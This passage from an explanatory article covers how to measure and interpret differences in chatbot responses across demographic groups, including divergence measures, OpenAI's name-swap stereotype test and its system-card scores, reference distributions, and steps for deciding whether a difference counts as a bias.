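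Taking the majority of a model's repeated answers often changes little because the answers are so similar, and it can't correct a mistake the model makes every time. Qi and colleagues asked for each voter's choice five times. Claude gave the same answer all five times for more than 99% of voters, and Llama did so for 84–90%. The largest error for a racial group did not differ significantly between a single run and the majority of five.

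They also prove that averaging the shares from several runs can't give a larger error than the worst single run, but majority voting has no such guarantee. In their data, majority voting gave a larger error than the worst run for only one of 46 groups, but a larger error than the average run for 16.

Research on image models shows that combining predictions can widen gaps between groups on real data. In *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) averaged the predicted probabilities of ten models and chose the likelier answer. When the models classified people in photographs as young or old, combining them raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. It also widened the gap between how often women and men were classified as young by 2.2 points. Such changes occurred mainly when the individual models already had a substantial gap.

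Other questions may therefore show a fall like the one Zhong and colleagues found in the income experiment, from 0.16 to about 0.09, but this is not guaranteed. If the replies are free text, someone also has to sort them into categories before taking a vote.

Zhong and colleagues also report that mitigation made predictions for different paraphrases agree more often. In the hardest setting, agreement rose from 74.1% to 93.8% of cases. This gain in consistency doesn't measure the gap between groups, because a model that always advises women to rest and men to see a doctor is perfectly consistent within each group.

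### What to report

This kind of information is often missing. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The US standards agency NIST likewise warns, in its announcement *New Report*, that common ways of analysing benchmarks can rest on implicit assumptions or fail to quantify uncertainty accurately.

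A study that compares response distributions should state:

1. **The comparison.** Say whether the groups are users or people described in the prompts, and what makes two prompts versions of the same task. If the prompts come from an existing dataset, explain any changes and why it suits the new purpose, as Bean and colleagues recommend.
2. **The sample.** Give the number of tasks, rewrites per task and responses per rewrite for each group, both before and after any filtering.
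3. **The prompts.** Publish them all, along with the share of rewrites in each group that are refusals or leave out a fact.
4. **The model.** Name the exact version and settings. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a reporting standard for software engineering, also asks for the date and time of the runs and for random seeds where the provider supports them.
5. **The categories.** Explain how responses became categories and which part of each response counted. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) recommends checking automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample.
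6. **The distance.** Name the measure and the base of the logarithm, and say whether the figures are pooled or task by task. Include the number of responses in each category, so that readers can recalculate the result.
7. **Chance.** Report the noise floor, a permutation p-value and a confidence interval for the main difference.
8. **Any remedy.** Test it on prompts that still contain the original cues, and check whether the responses remain useful.

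## Deciding whether a difference is a bias

A permutation test can show that a chatbot responds differently to two groups, and a confidence interval can show by how much. Neither can show that the difference is wrong, because that depends on the last assumption on the list, that the groups ought to receive the same responses. This assumption is a judgement about the task and what users are owed, so collecting more replies from the model can't establish it.

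### When the right answer depends on who asks

Suppose a user describes working unpaid overtime and asks whether their employer broke the law. The answer depends on the country, the job and the contract, but not on the user's gender. A lawyer can confirm this more easily than they could write an answer key, because they don't have to work out whether the employer broke the law.

If the chatbot tells 70% of men and 55% of women who report the same facts that their employer broke the law, one group gets the right answer 15 percentage points less often than the other. That group is women if the employer did break the law and men if it didn't. The evaluator therefore knows the size of the accuracy gap without knowing which group it hurts.

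A small change to the question can make one attribute relevant. Suppose the user says their boss fired them to make room for somebody younger. The main US federal law against age discrimination at work protects people aged 40 and over, so the right answer may differ between a 35-year-old and a 55-year-old, though it is still the same for women and men. The evaluator therefore has to judge relevance separately for each task and each attribute.

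In medicine, sex and age are often relevant. When a 30-year-old woman reports sudden pain in her lower abdomen, a doctor has to consider a pregnancy outside the womb, which can kill her. A chatbot that gave her the same reply as a 30-year-old man would leave out the most urgent possibility.

Differences in matters of taste are harder to judge. Eloundou and colleagues found that their ratings for harmful racial stereotypes were generally lower than those for gender, except in restaurant recommendations, where the model might suggest an Asian restaurant to a user with an Asian-sounding name. They argue that a name doesn't reliably reveal a person's background, which is a reason to ignore it, but that even a weak clue can help if the aim is to be as useful as possible on average.

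Such a guess may help only a little. In an invented example, groups A and B are the same size, and 60% of group A but 40% of group B prefer short answers.

| What the chatbot does | Users who get the length they prefer | TV |
|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone short answers | 50% | 0 |
| Guesses from the group: short for A, long for B | 60% | 1 |
| Asks each user | 100% | 0.20 |

Guessing users' preferences suits ten more users in every hundred and produces the largest possible divergence. If the model asks for their preferences instead, every user gets a suitable response, and nobody has reason to object to the remaining TV of 0.20. But in a test that varies only the name, no user has stated a preference, so any difference comes from a guess and an evaluator can't excuse it as something the users asked for.

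### The case for treating groups differently

Angelina Wang, Michelle Phan and colleagues argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) that equal treatment can be an error, because a good answer sometimes has to take group membership into account. For example, the US military draft applies to men but not to women, and calling a Muslim person a terrorist may do more harm than calling a girl one. They separate questions of fact, like the draft, from questions of value, like the insult, because people can check facts but have to argue about values. In their view, most fairness research treats ignoring group membership as the ideal. They tested ten models on about 16,000 questions and found that existing methods of reducing bias can make models worse at recognizing when group differences matter.

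The argument has a simple mathematical form. Suppose that the responses in a set C are correct for one group, those in a set C′ are correct for the other, and no response is in both. With P and Q as the two groups' response distributions, the accuracies are P(C) and Q(C′). Since Q(C′) is at most 1 − Q(C), and P(C) − Q(C) is at most TV,

average accuracy ≤ (1 + TV) / 2

If a man and a woman each ask a chatbot whether the US could draft them, the right answers differ. If the chatbot may answer only yes or no, a TV of zero limits its average accuracy to 50%, and a TV of 0.10 limits it to 55%. It can be right every time only if the TV is 1. A low TV guaranteed a small accuracy gap when the right answers were the same for both groups, but here it guarantees many wrong answers.

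A chatbot that writes freely can avoid this limit. It can tell everyone that the draft applies to men and not to women, which is correct for both users and gives a TV of zero. This also works for the abdominal pain if every reply includes a warning for anyone who could be pregnant. But it makes replies longer, and a frightened reader may miss the line that applies to them. An evaluator who allows only a yes or a no rules out such replies and may then mistake a sensible policy for a bad one.

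The usual reply to this argument is that evaluators can choose tasks where group membership is irrelevant. Kearney and colleagues did this by having a doctor check their medical questions. On such tasks, facts about the groups can't justify a difference in responses. Many everyday requests qualify, such as asking for help with unpaid overtime or a broken boiler.

This is a good reply, but it limits the conclusion to the chosen tasks. It also rewards a model that ignores the user's group even where it matters, as in the abdominal pain case. The evaluator can catch this by adding tasks where the answer should differ between groups. If 40 tasks are neutral and 10 are not, a model with a divergence near zero on all 50 has probably got the 10 wrong, unless its replies cover both groups.

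A difference can also be harmless even when the user's group is irrelevant to the request. For example, gender has no bearing on what makes a good bedtime story about a dragon, but two groups could get different dragon stories that serve them equally well.

### What the divergence leaves out

Even if the evaluator publishes the underlying shares along with TV or JSD, readers may not know which group is worse off. Suppose that, among users with a cough, a chatbot tells 60% of women and 50% of men to see a doctor. The advice favours women if the coughs are serious, but if they would clear up without treatment, it sends a larger share of women to the doctor unnecessarily.

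The divergence also doesn't measure how harmful a response is. Suppose a chatbot tells 1% of one group, and nobody in another, to take a dangerous dose of a painkiller. In a separate test, it greets 70% of one group and 50% of the other with "Dear". Someone scores each response's harm from 0 to 100, giving the dangerous dose 100 and everything else 0.

| Difference | TV | JSD in bits | Gap in average harm |
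|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting, 70% and 50% | 0.20 | 0.030 | 0 |
| Dangerous dose, 1% and 0% | 0.01 | 0.005 | 1 |

TV is twenty times as high for the greeting as for the painkiller, and JSD is six times as high. Yet if a million members of the affected group asked about the painkiller, 10,000 of them would get the dangerous advice. The last column is the sum, over all responses, of the harm score times P(y) − Q(y). Unlike D, this sum can be positive or negative, so it shows which group is worse off and by how much, but somebody has to choose the harm scores.

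Average quality scores can hide the same problem. If a grader gives 99 replies nine out of ten and one reply zero, the average is 8.91, and few evaluators would worry about a drop of 0.09 from nine.

Rare harms are also hard to find. An evaluator who sees no dangerous replies among 100 can rule out only rates above about 3%, at 95% confidence. When two groups have samples of equal size and one has no dangerous replies, the other must have at least six for the difference to be significant at the 5% level in an exact test. If the true rates are 1% and 0%, the evaluator needs about 790 replies per group for an 80% chance of seeing at least six. If they are 0.1% and 0%, the evaluator needs about 7,900 per group. Finding prompts that are likely to produce the harm and testing those intensively is more efficient, but the measured rates will be higher than in ordinary use.

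*HALF* (2025), a benchmark built from 12 datasets, accounts for severity by giving each application a weight of 3, 2 or 1 according to how much harm bias could do in it. This is easy to apply, and *HALF* acknowledges that the categories involve subjective judgement and that users can adjust the weights. But every response within an application gets the same weight, however much harm it could do. General-purpose chatbots get the lowest weight, on the grounds that their users usually have other sources and understand the system's limits. People also ask these chatbots about chest pain, though, and a dangerous reply could do serious harm. A ratio of three to one also seems small for the difference between a badly written summary and advice that leads to a poisoning.

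Finally, D doesn't measure how well a chatbot serves its users. If a chatbot gives everyone with chest pain the same bad advice, to lie down and rest, D is zero. Eloundou and colleagues point out that a chatbot that never responds has no name bias.

### How OpenAI adds direction and harm

The study by Eloundou and colleagues is the largest attempt to measure both differences in how users are treated and the harm those differences do. They collected real requests from ChatGPT subscribers, mostly from late 2023, removed personal information, and kept about 1.1 million English prompts. They sorted these into 66 tasks, such as "write a story" and "debug code", across nine domains. The tasks cover only about 30% of what people asked, so they also drew a random sample of all chats.

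The test works as follows.

1. Take the first message of a chat and send it again under a stored name typical of one group, then under a name typical of the other. Later messages are no use, because the user wrote them in answer to a reply that may now be different.
2. Show a judge model, GPT-4o, the request and both replies, without revealing which reply went to which group.
3. Ask whether giving reply 1 to a woman and reply 2 to a man would represent a harmful stereotype, whether the opposite assignment would, or whether neither would.
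4. Repeat with the replies in the other order and average the results, because judges can favour whichever reply comes first.
5. Calculate how often the actual assignment matches the stereotype, and subtract how often it matches the reverse.

The subtraction removes pairs that look stereotyped only because replies vary at random, as in the coin-toss version of the "ece" request. It works because the judge is blind to which group received which reply. When the researchers gave GPT-4o this information, it called nearly any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did the same after they swapped the groups. A judge that sees only the two texts has to choose one direction, so swapping the groups reverses the score. If the groups' response distributions are identical, the average score is therefore exactly zero, whatever the judge counts as a stereotype.

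This also links the net stereotype rate to TV. For any prompt, the two groups' distributions have a common part with a total probability of 1 − TV. When both replies come from that part, which happens with probability (1 − TV)², positive and negative scores cancel on average. Only the remaining pairs can contribute, so

|net stereotype rate| ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²

A net rate of 2% therefore requires a TV of at least 0.01. But TV can be 1 while the net rate is zero, if the judge finds nothing stereotyped in the difference. A low rate does not rule out large differences of other kinds, including harmful ones. If a chatbot gave women worse advice about boilers in a way that fitted no stereotype, this measure would not detect it.

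### What the study found

Eloundou and colleagues tested six models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview. On random chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1%. The averages for individual tasks were below 1%, except for GPT-3.5 Turbo's average for stories. Open-ended requests such as stories had the highest rates, presumably because they give the model the most freedom.

For GPT-4o mini, the reverse rate was about a tenth of the forward rate across tasks. Random variation alone would have made the two rates equal, so most of the stereotyped pairs, though rare, were not due to chance.

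Rates were also about twice as high when the name was in ChatGPT's memory as when it was in the user's custom instructions. The message that accompanies custom instructions tells the model that the profile is irrelevant to 99% of requests, which may explain the gap.

The quality grades showed no significant difference between genders or between races. This is what one would hope to see, but showing that quality was equivalent would require an equivalence test. GPT-4o also graded the replies of GPT-4o mini, and it may miss the same flaws that GPT-4o mini does.

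A low rate could also mean that the measure detects very little. To check, the researchers applied it to versions of four of the models from before reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards preferred replies. On 19 tasks, most chosen because they had shown bias, the rates were roughly 3 to 12 times as high as in the finished models, so the measure can evidently detect a large bias.

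People's ratings support the gender results much better than the racial ones. The researchers asked a diverse group of paid raters the same question they had asked the judge and compared the answers.

| Comparison | Correlation with average human rating | Same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90% |
| Asian and White | 0.75 | 68% |
| Black and White | 0.67 | 74% |
| Hispanic and White | 0.34 | 42% |

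Even the 0.86 is probably a little too high, because it comes from 50 pairs of replies selected to span the whole range of ratings, and a wide range tends to raise a correlation. Most ordinary pairs score close to zero. The researchers tried six other judges and saw no substantial improvement overall, but Llama 3.1 405B reached 0.69 for the Hispanic comparison, twice GPT-4o's figure. An evaluator who studies race should compare several judges' ratings with those of people from the groups concerned before relying on any of the judges.

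To find differences that aren't stereotypes, the researchers also had GPT-4o read batches of replies, propose features that might distinguish the groups and then label every pair for each feature. It labeled the reply to the woman as simpler in language in 52.1% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. In 52.7% of story pairs, it picked the reply to the woman as the one that used female pronouns more often for the main character. These results are useful because they show the direction of each difference, but people often disagreed with the labels. For simpler language, the correlation with human ratings was only 0.48. It also isn't clear that giving a female user a story with a female main character harms her.

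Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that groups also differ in how they write and what they ask about, and that a test that changes only the name can't detect a bias triggered by either. ChatGPT had access to a name in only about 15% of chats at the time, but it always saw the user's wording. The study covers only English, two genders and four racial groups, and the researchers could not tell how the differences in responses affected people's lives. It is also a company's study of its own products, based on private chats that outsiders can't examine.

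### The test in later system cards

OpenAI still uses a version of this test in some of its system cards, the safety reports published with new models. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the current form. The user opens with a greeting such as "Hi, I'm Ashley", the model offers to help, and the user then makes a request, such as for a fairytale. The test has more than 600 requests and uses typically male or typically female names. It no longer covers race. GPT-4o, now more than two years old, is still the judge.

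OpenAI picked the requests because GPT-4o mini had shown a high rate of bias on them. It considers them about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, so it divides the result by ten before publishing it. The GPT-5.6 card shows its results only in a chart, but OpenAI gave figures for four earlier models in the GPT-5.5 card. The last column below shows those figures before the division.

| Model | Published score | Rate on the difficult requests |
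|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.0128 | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.00997 | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.0088 | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0112 | 11.2% |

OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 as on par with GPT-5.1 and within the confidence intervals of the other two, so these figures show no clear trend.

The published scores are not directly comparable with the 2024 results. Each score is the rate measured on difficult requests divided by ten, which is a guess at the rate in everyday use. A score of 0.0112 means 1.1%, more than ten times the rate that Eloundou and colleagues found on random chats. The newer models could be more biased, but the difference may have more mundane causes. The name now appears in the conversation itself, the requests are different, and ten is a round number that may be far too small a divisor.

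The choice of requests also favours newer models. A request that brought out bias in GPT-4o mini may not bring it out in GPT-5.5, which could have other weaknesses that nobody has looked for. Keeping the same requests and judge makes scores comparable over time, but an evaluator should add fresh requests for each new model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers health, jailbreaks and monitoring at length but has no section on bias or fairness, and neither does its appendix on the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Readers therefore can't tell from the card whether the rate of roughly one in ten on difficult requests has changed. The omission doesn't show that the models got worse or that OpenAI stopped testing.

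### Comparing each group with a reference

Another way to add direction is to compare each group's responses with a reference distribution, the distribution of responses that group ought to get. For example, a large panel of doctors could read the same message and say what they would advise. Suppose 80% would tell the patient to see a doctor today and 20% would say to wait. Here is how three invented chatbots compare.

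| | Women told "today" | Men told "today" | D | Women's TV from doctors | Men's TV from doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 50% | 80% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Chatbot B | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Chatbot C | 65% | 95% | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The reference shows that women are no better off with B than with A and that men are worse off, even though B scores best of the three on D. It also shows that A gives poor advice only to women, while C is too relaxed with women and too cautious with men.

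The reference can differ between groups, which addresses the objection from difference awareness. If doctors would say "today" to 80% of women and 50% of men because of a possible pregnancy, D should be 0.30. By the triangle inequality, the two groups' distances from their own references add up to at least the difference between this D and the chatbot's D. If the chatbot's D is zero, those distances therefore total at least 0.30. A D of 0.30 doesn't show that the chatbot matches the references, since it might say "today" to 50% of women and 80% of men.

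This brings back a kind of answer key, though a looser one that allows several acceptable responses. Somebody still has to write it and defend it. If doctors take one group's pain less seriously, their advice will carry that bias into the reference, and a chatbot that copies it will score perfectly. Small panels are also noisy. If doctors in general are evenly split between two answers, a panel of ten will differ from that split by a TV of 0.12 on average.

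It is also unclear whether a chatbot should match a split in expert opinion. If 70% of doctors would say to rest and 30% would say to come in, a chatbot that always gave the majority's advice would have a TV of 0.30 from the panel. Many patients would still prefer it to a chatbot that chose its advice at random, in the same 70/30 proportions.

Another reference, which needs no experts, is the model's own distribution when the prompt contains no cue. Comparing each group with this default shows which group's responses differ from it. But the default isn't neutral. Two of the models that Tonneau and colleagues tested classified nearly all users without a cue as White. If White users' responses match the default, that may only be because the model classifies users as White when there is no cue.

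### From a measured difference to a finding

The following steps use the overtime question, with 50 names and 1,000 replies per group.

1. **Write down what ought to happen before collecting replies.** For each task and attribute, a specialist decides whether the right response could depend on the group and gives a reason. Here a lawyer says that gender is irrelevant. If specialists disagree, the evaluator can still report a difference but shouldn't call it a bias.
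2. **Establish that there is a difference.** The chatbot says yes to 70% of men and 55% of women. If the rate varies between names with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 9 to 21 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Had the interval included zero, the evaluator would report the range of gaps it allows, not that the chatbot is fair.
3. **Rule out a difference in the request.** The wording is identical apart from the name, so the facts are the same. With dialect or earlier conversations, the evaluator would have to check this, and would also repeat the test with another cue, because cues for the same group can disagree.
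4. **Find out who is worse off.** The lawyer now works out the answer for the facts in the prompt. If the employer broke the law, women are 15 points less likely to hear it. For advice with no single right answer, raters who don't know the user's group can compare the replies, and a judge model can help once its ratings agree with theirs.
5. **Judge how much it matters.** A woman who wrongly hears that she has no claim may lose the money. The evaluator estimates the harm to one user and the number of users affected, and looks separately for rare responses that would be dangerous to anyone.
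6. **Check the level for both groups.** If the employer broke the law, the chatbot is also wrong for 30% of men. Bringing women up to 70% would close the gap and leave nearly a third of everyone with bad advice.
7. **Claim only what the steps support.** After step 3, the evaluator can say that the chatbot answers this question differently for users with typically male and typically female names, and that gender gives it no reason to. After step 5, they can say that the difference puts women at a disadvantage, and roughly how large the loss is. A difference that fails step 1, like the warning about pregnancy, belongs in the report as a justified difference, with the specialist's reason beside it.
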